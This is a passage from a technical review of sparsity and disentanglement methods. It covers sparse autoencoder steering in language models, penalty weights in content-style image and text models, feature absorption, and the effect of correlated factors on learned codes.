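- Top-K SAEs keep the 128 largest features for each input and set the rest to zero.
- SpADE SAEs activate features according to their distance from the input, which allows for more irregular arrangements of concepts.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from differences between pairs of sentences, with an L1 limit on how many features change.

They compared these with public SAEs trained on ordinary text and with linear probes (classifiers trained on the concept labels). The experiments test whether features that look separate when read also act separately when changed. They do not test Theorem 2 itself, because the SAEs limit how many features are active for each sentence, or change between two sentences, rather than how many features a concept uses.

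### Reading the concepts

Mueller and colleagues first measured the MCC, using the single feature most correlated with each concept value. They chose the features on the training sentences and scored them on the test sentences, which guards against high scores that can arise by chance when there are many features to choose from.

Probes did best by a wide margin until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Probe and SpADE scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. SSAE scores stayed steady even when positive sentiment and science always occurred together, as the theory behind SSAEs predicts. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs scored best among the SAEs trained on these sentences, but all the SAEs scored well below the ideal. A second experiment, with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair, gave similar results.

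The disentanglement and completeness scores help explain the low MCC. Disentanglement was high for every kind of SAE, so most features were informative about only one concept. Completeness was relatively low, so each concept was spread across several features. Simple classifiers could still recover the concepts almost perfectly from the full set of features.

Mueller and colleagues tested how many features are needed to read a concept by training probes that could use only a limited number. Performance levelled off at around ten features for most SAEs, but was still improving at 50 for ReLU SAEs. In most cases, then, a concept could be read from fairly few features, but one was not enough.

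The high disentanglement score may overstate how well the concepts are separated. Joshi and colleagues show that this score can be too high for mixed codes when there are more coordinates than factors, and these SAEs have thousands of features for four concepts. Still, the results led Mueller and colleagues to expect selective steering. They predicted that any failure would come from a feature having too little effect on its own concept, rather than from its effects on other concepts.

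### Steering the concepts

For each concept value, such as past tense, they set the most correlated feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They then ran the rest of the language model and used probes on its final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They also added back the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reproduce, so that reconstruction errors would not count as effects of steering.

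From these changes they calculated two scores, selectivity and independence. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target concept with its total effect on the other concepts. Independence divides the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept by the total effect that the other concepts' features have on it. In the sheared cat code, the hat is completely independent because raising z₂ doesn't change it, even though the selectivity of z₁ is only 1.

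The table shows average scores, with the highest score for any single concept value in parentheses. "Correlation" is the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
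| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the log-odds of the intended concept, but every average selectivity score is below 1, so the combined effect on unrelated concepts was typically larger than the effect on the target. That combined effect covers seven to nine concept values, so a feature that affected everything equally would score only 0.11–0.14. At a selectivity of 0.29, the target changes roughly two to three times as much as an average unrelated value, and at 0.84, six to eight times as much.

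Correlation in the training data does not seem to be the main cause. Selectivity was already low at a correlation of 0.1, and in four of the six comparisons it was higher at 0.9.

Sparser features may help. Top-K SAEs set 98–99% of their features to zero, while ReLU SAEs set only about half to zero, and the Top-K SAEs were more selective in every comparison. But most SSAE features were also zero, and SSAEs were less selective than Top-K SAEs. The SSAEs used the last layer of the language model instead of a middle one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

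The measurement may account for some of the side effects. Mueller and colleagues used ordinary sentences to confirm that each final-layer probe detected its own concept and performed at chance on the others. But setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may produce activations unlike any the probes were trained on, and a probe may then respond to changes that have little to do with its concept.

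### How steering can be additive but not selective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interfere with each other. They steered two features separately, added up the changes in the log-odds of a concept, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. The sum predicted the combined change almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for both language models and all the SAEs tested, even at a correlation of 0.9. They call features whose effects add up in this way disjoint.

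It may seem odd that features can have widespread side effects without interfering with each other, but the sheared cat code has both properties:

| Edit | Change in hat | Change in coat |
|---|---|---|
| Raise z₁ by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Raise z₂ by 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise both by 1 | +1 | 0 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two. The same is true of any code from which the generator recovers the factors by a linear formula, however thoroughly the code mixes them. Additivity means that the effect of one edit does not depend on whether the other is made, but each edit can still affect any number of factors. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two mechanisms operate in separate parts of the activations does not establish that they are independent. To establish that, researchers have to make the change and measure the output.

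Additivity is still useful because it makes side effects predictable, which makes it possible to cancel them. In the cat code, raising z₂ along with z₁ restores the coat. A researcher who measured the effects of many SAE features might be able to combine the features in the same way, though the edit would be less sparse. Mueller and colleagues tested additivity only for pairs of features and two target concepts, so it is unclear how well larger combinations would work.

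### Features that detect and features that control

A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input may have little effect on how the model expresses that concept in its output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next, and scores each feature for both roles.

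Both scores use the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that the feature would promote most if its direction were fed straight into the model's output layer. The input score is the share of tokens from this list among those that activate the feature most strongly. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the list when the feature is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

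Arad and colleagues tested 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

One early feature, for example, responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not produce text about the concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A later feature promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair.

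Discarding features with low output scores made steering more effective. The average number of intended words in each generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 with all features to 1.1–1.4 with only the highest-scoring ones. Discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Choosing later layers does not fully explain the improvement, because among features from later layers alone, the average still rose from about 0.8 to the same range. This test favors the output score somewhat, since both use the same list of words.

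AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test because it uses another language model to check whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Wu and colleagues had found that SAEs steered poorly. The table compares their scores on Gemma-2-9B with those of Arad and colleagues; higher is better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
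|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores reported in AxBench, but compared with their own run using all features, selection improved the score by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The average for selection also leaves out concepts whose features did not pass the threshold, while the averages for other methods include them. Selection can find features that steer well, but not for every concept, and asking for the concept in the prompt still worked much better.

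Steering with several related features may also help, because a concept is often split across them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the target behavior tend to steer about equally well, so including them can make steering more effective.

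Choosing features by their effects can make steering stronger and more fluent, but it did not make steering selective in the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues used gradients to choose the features with the largest effects on the final-layer probes. The intended changes became much larger, but selectivity and independence generally fell slightly. This makes sense, because a search for features with large effects on a target does not exclude features that also affect other things.

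### The same edit in different contexts

A task mask relies on its coordinates having similar effects throughout the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption in Gemma-2-2B by removing the same SAE feature in many contexts and recording how the model's scores for possible next words changed.

Few features changed the scores in the same direction every time. Features linked to stable facts, such as the country a city is in, were more consistent, though even these usually had effects in several directions. Features that supported an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, had much more scattered effects. This scatter is not necessarily a fault, since the correct word to copy differs between texts. Such a feature can be interpretable and important to the model without giving a user a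 consistent way to steer it.

Their factual test also shows how many coordinates an edit may need. The aim was to transfer a city's country from one prompt to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, without changing properties such as the city's language and continent. A learned on-off mask for this task selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a Top-K SAE. The mask had to work for many cities and countries, so each edit may have relied on far fewer features. Still, Mueller and colleagues could read a concept from only about ten features, although the models' tasks and SAEs differed.

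### From sentences to pictures

The calculation with the sheared code applies to any generator, but we can't tell from the experiments how often image generators have the same problem. Mueller and colleagues used small models and artificial sentences with only four concepts, all of them categorical rather than continuous like coat darkness. They also say they designed the study to explain when steering fails, not to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Arad and colleagues used a larger model and more varied concepts, but they steered one feature at a time and did not measure its effects on a set of unrelated concepts.

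An SAE describes activations partway through an already trained language model, and the later layers can respond to an edit in ways that the SAE's training didn't account for. An image generator trained together with its mask can adapt to the edits, which may make them more selective, but only if the training objective measures the factors that should stay the same.

Related problems occur in image models. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note that when researchers represent concepts as directions in a network's latent space, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" in celebrity photographs are often similar. Moving a representation along one direction then also moves it partly along the other, so an edit meant to add a beard may also make the representation more like that of a man in a tie.

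## What happens when the penalty is missing, too weak or too strong

Every sparsity penalty has a weight, λ, that the user must choose. Real models fit the data imperfectly, and a larger λ can always produce a sparser code that fits worse, so the user may be setting the number of factors through λ without knowing it. On the first view, λ should hardly matter, but this assumes a perfect fit, where the sparsest code already has the right number of coordinates. One set of experiments with image generators suggests that λ matters little, while experiments with text and with sparse autoencoders suggest that it matters a lot.

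### How a style code can absorb the content

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, by Sagar Shrestha and Xiao Fu, makes the strongest case that a penalty can find the right number of latent dimensions. They divide the latent code into content, whose distribution is the same in every domain, and style, whose distribution differs between domains. If the domains are cats and dogs, an animal's pose is content and its breed is style. The method doesn't need pictures of a cat and a dog in the same pose.

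The method looks for a code that loses no information, in which the content part has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the style part within each domain. This recovers content and style as two blocks, even with only two domains, if the user gives each part exactly the right number of coordinates, the true content and style are independent, and the styles differ enough between domains. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) proves a related result that does not require independence.

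Users rarely know how many coordinates each part of the code needs, so they might give both parts plenty. Suppose one number p describes each animal's pose, one number b describes its breed, and each part of the code has two coordinates.

| Content code | Style code | Nonzero style coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (p, 0) | (b, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (b, p) | 2 |

The code in the second row also meets both conditions, because a constant has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of everything. But a constant content code is useless, and changing the style can now change the pose.

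Shrestha and Fu exclude codes that put content in the style coordinates by choosing the code with the fewest nonzero style coordinates on average. They prove that this recovers content and style as blocks, provided that each part has at least as many coordinates as it needs. If the true style has d dimensions and the content code has lost some of the content, the style code must carry the missing content as well as the style. A continuous map cannot reduce d+1 independent numbers to d without losing information, so the style code needs at least d+1 nonzero coordinates for some pictures. The true code never needs more than d, so it is sparser. The content code cannot carry style either, because its distribution would then differ between domains.

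### Cats and digits without the penalty

The image generator uses separate networks to turn random noise into 384 content coordinates and 128 style coordinates. All domains share one content network, but each has its own style network, so the two conditions hold automatically. An L1 penalty on the style code replaces the count of nonzero coordinates, with a weight of 0.3 in all the main experiments.

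Shrestha and Fu tested the penalty by generating rows of cats, with one content code per row and several style codes. Without the penalty, the pose hardly varied from row to row, so the content code had become nearly constant, as the theory predicts. With the penalty, the pose differed between rows, and each row contained different types of cat. The content code feeds the first five layers of a StyleGAN-type generator, which mostly determine pose and general shape. This design already favors putting pose in the content code, but it was evidently not enough without the penalty.

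A second comparison used handwritten digits, randomly coloured in one domain and rotated by up to 70 degrees in the other. With a penalty weight of 0.15, the same content code produced the same digit in both domains. With no penalty, some digits changed between domains, and changing the style code could change the digit as well as its colour or rotation. This is a clearer test than the cats because anyone can check which digit a picture shows. However, both comparisons rest on sample pictures. A digit classifier could have measured how often the digit changes.

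The numerical comparison is with i-StyleGAN, which uses a sparse mask instead. Style diversity is the average perceptual distance between pictures with the same content but different styles. Higher diversity and lower FID are better.

| Pictures | Diversity, Shrestha and Fu | Diversity, i-StyleGAN | FID, Shrestha and Fu | FID, i-StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ (cats, dogs, wild animals) | 0.50 | 0.16 | 6.19 | 6.28 |
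| CelebA-HQ (men, women) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5.70 | 5.91 |
| CelebA-7 (seven groups by hair colour, gender or age) | 0.26 | 0.07 | 5.27 | 5.18 |

For a fixed pose, i-StyleGAN kept producing nearly the same animal, while the new model produced three to five times as much variety at similar quality. However, diversity does not measure separation, because a style code that also encoded the pose would produce varied pictures too. The model without a penalty might therefore score well. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as i-StyleGAN's style networks having to transform each coordinate separately. The cat and digit results are therefore better evidence about the penalty than these scores.

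Shrestha and Fu found that the results were not very sensitive to the penalty's weight, and explained that any positive weight encourages sparsity. Replacing L1 with a penalty that favors zeros more strongly gave similar separation. But they don't report scores for a range of weights or how many of the 128 style coordinates stayed active. Nothing in the objective fixes the scale of the style code, so a larger weight may mostly shrink the coordinates rather than reduce the number that are active.

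A penalty can remove coordinates that a model doesn't need, but it can't add missing ones, so choosing too small a code still causes problems. With 8 content and 504 style coordinates, changing the style of a cat also changed its pose. With 504 content and 8 style coordinates, it barely changed the cat's appearance. The FID scores, which measure picture quality, did not reveal either problem. They were 6.01 and 6.08, slightly better than the main model's 6.19.

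### When the penalty empties the style code

The opposite failure appears in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, by Hanqi Yan, Lingjing Kong and colleagues. Their VAE rewrites sentences, such as restaurant or film reviews, to change the sentiment (the style) while keeping the subject (the content). Because sentiment often depends on only a few words, they apply their Jacobian penalty only to the style code.

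Yan and colleagues prove that the sparsest style influence identifies the content if every style factor affects fewer outputs than every content factor. The theorem assumes the sizes of the two codes are known, but in practice the user has to choose them. They warn that if the content code is too large, the penalty can push the sentiment into it. The penalty doesn't apply to the content columns, so the model can store the sentiment there without increasing the penalty and leave the style code with no effect on the sentence.

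They add two terms to prevent this. An overlap penalty discourages the content code from influencing outputs that the style code affects strongly and the content code only weakly. A trainable mask on the content code then reduces its effective size. The table shows the results as they added each term. Each cell gives the percentage of rewritten sentences with the intended sentiment, according to a classifier, followed by BLEU, which measures word overlap with the original sentence.

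| Terms in the objective | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sparsity terms | 28.7 / 39.6 | 22.1 / 49.0 | 33.5 / 45.3 | 41.5 / 31.6 |
| Style penalty | 21.6 / 56.6 | 13.2 / 56.3 | 27.1 / 62.7 | 27.3 / 48.2 |
| Style and overlap penalties | 30.2 / 52.0 | 33.7 / 49.1 | 33.1 / 58.5 | 38.1 / 41.7 |
| Both penalties and content mask | 32.4 / 45.1 | 34.3 / 50.1 | 34.5 / 52.3 | 38.5 / 42.4 |

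With the style penalty alone, the model preserved more of the original words on all four data sets but changed the sentiment less often, as one would expect if the style code were losing its influence. The overlap penalty accounts for most of the recovery. The mask improved accuracy by at most about two points, so the evidence that it solves the problem is modest.

Yan and colleagues describe their model as "relatively sensitive" to the weight of the style penalty. As they increased the weight from 0.0001 to 0.001 and then 0.01, accuracy generally fell while BLEU rose. The best compromise was at 0.0001, the smallest weight they tried, so a smaller one might have worked better.

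### Why the weight matters in one model and not the other

These results are compatible, because an L1 penalty keeps a coordinate only if using it improves the fit at a rate greater than λ. That rate depends on whether an unpenalized part of the code can carry the same information.

In Shrestha and Fu's model, pose can move from the style code to the content code without worsening the fit, so any positive penalty weight favors that move. Breed cannot move, because the content code must have the same distribution in every domain. If the style coordinate for breed improves the fit at a rate of 2, any weight between 0 and 2 keeps breed in the style code and removes pose.

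Yan and colleagues let the content distribution vary, because restaurant reviews and film reviews have different subjects. The content code can therefore encode sentiment too. If keeping sentiment in the style code improves the fit at a rate of only 0.01, any weight above 0.01 removes it from that code. The weight should therefore matter a lot when the penalty alone determines which code holds the wanted factors, and little when some other constraint does.

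The penalty weight λ can change the size of an edit even when it doesn't change which coordinates are kept. In the earlier hat-classifier example, every weight between 0 and 2 keeps the hat coordinate and drops the coat, but the mask entry for the hat is 1 − λ/2, so a weight of 1 applies only half of the hat edit. A user who checks only which coordinates are kept would miss this effect.

### Sparse autoencoders with too few active features

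A standard SAE applies the same kind of sparsity limit to all its features, so no unrestricted part of the code can encode the information that the limit excludes. If the limit allows fewer active features than the input has factors, some features have to represent several factors at once.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with synthetic data made from known features. In one test, five features were each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. One feature was correlated with the other four. When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was allowed an average of two active features per input, it recovered all five. When the limit was 1.8, the SAE features for the other four each also included part of the correlated feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. If the correlation was negative, they included that part with a negative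 sign.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When SAEs were limited to 5 active features, every feature they learned was wrong to some extent. Many were still correct with a limit of 18, but others mixed several true features together. Too strict a limit was also harder to undo. SAEs that started at 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 did not fully recover.

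The mixing happens because it improves the fit. For example, if every input contains either a hat alone or a hat and glasses, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time, then an SAE with separate features for hat and glasses must leave something out whenever both are present. An SAE with one feature for "hat" and another for "hat and glasses" reconstructs every input exactly. At a limit of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features, so a researcher who compared SAEs by reconstruction error at the same sparsity would reject the correct one.

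In some of these experiments, the penalty did lead to roughly the right number of active features. JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero below a learned threshold, ended up close to the true number, 11, over a wide range of penalty weights. This is the best evidence here for the first view, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true number and varied the weight.

The true number of active features is unknown for language models, so the researchers measured how well a few SAE features could predict labels in more than 100 tasks. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, performance peaked at around 200 active features, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The researchers also proposed checking the average similarity between the directions that SAE features represent, which requires no labels. This similarity was lowest at the correct limit in the synthetic data, but on one Gemma layer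 it stayed almost flat over a wide range of limits. The check is therefore better at ruling out limits that are much too low than at finding the best one. There may not be a single best limit, because at 750 active features the limit seemed too high for some of Gemma's SAE features and too low for others.

### When no weight recovers the factors

The problem with hats and glasses would remain even if two features could be active at once. Both pairs of features would then reconstruct every input exactly. For an input with both accessories, the separate features have an L1 norm of 2, while a single combined feature with a unit-length direction has a norm of 1.41. Any positive L1 weight therefore favors the combined feature.

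Researchers call this absorption. The "hat" feature does not activate when glasses are also present, because another feature has taken over its role. *C²R* (2026) proves more generally that penalties applied to each input separately, including L1 and Top-K limits, favor the solution with absorption when two solutions reconstruct the data equally well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Increasing the penalty weight may therefore make this mixing worse.

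In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested five L1 weights on synthetic data with 256 known features, about six of them active at a time. In half of the 128 feature pairs, one feature occurred only when the other did. The table gives averages over 20 runs per weight. The match is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest SAE feature, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

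| L1 weight | Median match | True features with a match of at least 0.90 | Active features, relative to the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 13 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 12 times |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 13 times |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 19 times |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 20 times |

An intermediate weight worked best, but the SAEs still found a close match for only about 23 of the 256 features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout. The largest weight did not reduce the number of active features, apparently because the SAEs shrank activations instead of setting more of them to zero. Training twice as long at the best weight made almost no difference. None of the SAEs merged pairs of features the way the theory predicts, so they had not reached the minimum of the objective. A theorem about the sparsest solution may therefore be of little use for predicting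 what training finds.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso probably succeeded where Plascencia did not because their data was easier, as well as because they used a different type of SAE. Their 50 features were at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, while Plascencia packed 256 features into 64 dimensions, where they must overlap. Doubling the size of Plascencia's SAE at a penalty weight of 0.001 increased the share of features recovered from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any change in the weight did.

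### A sweep that could settle the question

An experiment with several penalty weights, known factors and many runs would also be informative for image generators. The coloured and rotated digits would suit it because three numbers determine the colour and one the rotation. A researcher could train Shrestha and Fu's model with penalty weights from zero to well above 0.3 and style codes of different sizes, such as 2, 8, 32 and 128 coordinates. The scale of the style code would have to stay fixed to close the loophole.

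Each run should record how many style coordinates remain active and how much information leaks between the style and content codes. Leakage can be measured by how often the digit changes when only the style code changes, and by how much the colour or rotation changes when only the content code changes. If the penalty recovers the number of factors, the count of active style coordinates should stay near three for coloured digits and one for rotated digits over a wide range of penalty weights and for any sufficiently large code. If the user's settings determine the count instead, it should fall steadily as the weight increases, or change with the size of the code.

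Repeating the sweep with a content code whose distribution can differ between domains would test whether the weight matters because of this freedom. The runs should also record FID and other scores that don't require the true factors, because a user with real pictures can't measure leakage directly and needs another way to tell that the weight is wrong.

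## When colour goes together with the target in the data

Shrestha and Fu coloured their digits at random, so colour gives no clue to which digit a picture shows. Real data sets are rarely like this. If most hatted cats in a data set are ginger, a ginger coat is evidence of a hat, and a model may learn to treat coat colour as relevant to the task. On the first view, a sparsity penalty should still leave coat colour out, because the hat doesn't depend on it. On the second, the data also need examples that break the link between hat and coat colour.

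### The reward for changing the coat

Suppose 90% of hatted cats and 50% of bareheaded cats are ginger. If an edit adds a perfect hat to every bareheaded cat without changing its coat, only 50% of the edited cats are ginger. A discriminator can then label ginger cats "real" and the rest "edited", which is correct for 90% of the real hatted cats and 50% of the edited ones, or 70% of an equal mixture. If the edit also turns 80% of the non-ginger cats ginger, 90% of the edited cats are ginger and colour no longer helps the discriminator. The training objective therefore rewards the colour change, because ginger is more common among real hatted cats than among bareheaded ones.

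A simplified loss that compares only averages shows how large a penalty has to be to outweigh this reward. Let the hat coordinate be 1 with a hat and 0 without, and the coat coordinate 1 for ginger and 0 otherwise. The hatted cats average (1, 0.9) and the others (0, 0.5). With the shift fixed at (1, 1), the task loss is

(1 − m_h)² + (0.4 − m_c)².

Without a penalty, the best mask is (1, 0.4). With an L1 penalty of weight λ, it is (1 − λ/2, 0.4 − λ/2) until λ reaches 0.8, where the coat entry becomes zero. A weight of 0.1 leaves most of the colour change in place. A weight of 0.8 leaves the coat unchanged but shrinks the hat entry to 0.6. An L0 penalty doesn't shrink the hat entry, and it sets the coat entry to zero if each nonzero entry adds more than 0.16 to the loss, because the coat entry can reduce the loss by at most 0.16.

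| Ginger among hatted cats | Ginger among others | L1 weights that keep only the hat | L0 weights that keep only the hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.8 to 2 | 0.16 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.6 to 2 | 0.64 to 1 |
| 100% | 0% | None | None |

Only the difference between the two groups' shares of ginger cats matters. If both groups were 90% ginger, any small positive weight would work. A user with colour labels can remove the difference by counting each non-ginger hatted cat nine times, which makes the hatted group half ginger.

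In the last row, hat and coat colour are perfectly correlated, so no method can determine from the data alone whether the task is "wearing a hat" or "being ginger". Someone has to supply outside information, such as a picture of a grey cat in a hat.

### Reading the hat despite the correlation

A penalty on the readout separates the hat from the coat more easily, because the coat adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the hat. For example, a linear predictor might have to reproduce h, where h and c each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ. With half the squared error as the loss and an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best predictor that uses only the hat has a weight of 1 − λ and leaves an error of λh. Giving the coat a small weight would reduce the loss at a rate of λρ and increase the penalty at a rate of λ, so the coat's weight stays at zero whenever ρ is below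 1. In the example with 90% and 50%, ρ is 0.44 if half of all cats wear hats, so any λ between 0 and 1 works.

With several relevant factors, the penalty can fail to exclude the coat. Suppose the task is to predict h + t, where t stands for a tie, hats and ties are independent, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the coat. Shrinkage leaves an error of λ(h + t), whose covariance with the coat is 1.2λ, so the coat receives a nonzero weight. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.86 for the hat, 0.86 for the tie and 0.07 for the coat. More data would not help, because this calculation already assumes unlimited data.

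Statisticians call the requirement that fails here the irrepresentable condition. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) gives the general formula. The covariances between irrelevant and relevant variables are multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the relevant ones, and the results must be below 1 in absolute value. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) notes that highly correlated variables can easily violate the condition.

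The coat can also be useful to a predictor because the labels are noisy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a test with red and green handwritten digits, where the label correlates more strongly with the colour than with the digit. The best predictor that ignores colour is right only 75% of the time, so a model that minimises its training error learns to use colour, and then fails on test pictures where colour and label are related differently. Under a penalty that left room for only one coordinate, the model would keep the colour and discard the digit. The paper's remedy is to train on several environments and look for a predictor that works in all of them, which is the kind of variety the second view requires.

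### Correlation can also mix the code

A code with one coordinate for the hat and one for the coat is less likely when the two are correlated. If the hat factor h and the coat factor c are Gaussians with equal spread and a positive correlation ρ, the clean code (h, c) does not fit a prior with independent coordinates. But h+c and h−c are uncorrelated for any ρ, so the rotated code, which mixes the two factors, fits the prior exactly after rescaling. If h and c were independent, both codes would fit equally well.

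Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are correlated and the model's prior has independent coordinates, the model can match the data distribution only if its code is entangled. A model with a disentangled code would sample the factors independently, so it would generate combinations that the data rarely contain.

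They then trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters in practice. Most were VAEs of the six types Locatello and colleagues had compared, trained without labels on pictures in which one pair of factors was correlated. The correlation is stronger when σ is smaller, where σ is the spread of the pair around a straight line as a fraction of the factors' range. The table gives their entanglement score for the correlated pair, and a higher score means the two factors are harder to separate.

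| Data set and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one coordinate typically changed size and angle together along the direction of the correlation, and another changed them along the perpendicular direction, as in (h+c, h−c). None of these methods penalised the number of coordinates a task uses, so the results show the problem a sparsity penalty would need to solve but don't test how well it would work.

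Träuble and colleagues used labelled pictures to separate two factors that a trained model had mixed. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the factors from the two mixed coordinates, and replaced the coordinates with the predictions. With only 100 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels brought the score down to 0.10, almost the level of an uncorrelated pair. Two of their data sets correlated an object's colour with its size or viewing angle. Colour is harder to correct in this way because a linear correction can fail for categories that have no natural order. A small neural network did better in such cases.

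Training on pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor worked even better and used no labels. These models often separated the factors perfectly, even though the factors were correlated in the pairs too.

Träuble and colleagues also found that standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the mixing of one correlated pair. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) correlated up to three pairs of factors in Shapes3D and reports that its method's disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. The method does not assume independent factors, so it may well be robust to these correlations, but an average over all factors could hide mixing within the correlated pairs.

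### Rare combinations and missing ones

In the example with 90% and 50%, one hatted cat in ten is not ginger, so that combination is uncommon but possible. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. They drop the requirement that coordinates be independent and require only that every combination of their values be possible, however rare.

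With h and c equal to 0 or 1, the clean code takes two values in each coordinate, and all four combinations occur. In the rotated code, h+c takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and h−c takes −1, 0 and 1, but only four of the nine combinations occur. Roth and colleagues penalise the largest distance from any missing combination to the nearest code that occurs, which is 0 for the clean code and 1 for the rotated one. This distance depends only on which combinations occur, however often they do. It is also 1 for the code (h, c+h), whose first coordinate depends only on the hat, but where editing that coordinate also changes the coat. The penalty can therefore rule out a code that requiring a sparse hat readout would allow.

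Across more than 20,000 models and up to 14 correlation settings, the penalty improved disentanglement by as much as 61% over standard VAEs. However, it cannot distinguish Gaussian factors from their rotations, because Gaussian factors can take any value and so every rotation passes the test. The test can also reject the correct code. If all cats with hats are ginger and no others are, a code that stores hat and coat separately fails because two of the four combinations never occur, while a code that stores both in one coordinate passes.

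Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022), in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, tackled this extreme case. In their training pictures, each shape always had the same colour. They supplied the missing knowledge as a small set of extra examples, which stand in for human feedback:

| Data set | Shapes × colours | Training pictures | Extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST digits | 10 × 10 | 60,000 | 600 |
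| Coloured dSprites | 3 × 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3D Shapes | 4 × 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The method reserves some coordinates for shape and others for colour. On 3D Shapes, shape gets the first four of 50 coordinates and colour gets the next four. In effect, the researchers choose the mask by hand, and training moves the right factor into it. One term of the loss pulls together the shape coordinates of two pictures with the same shape, which removes colour from those coordinates. Another term rewards a classifier that predicts the shape from the shape coordinates and penalises one that predicts it from the remaining coordinates.

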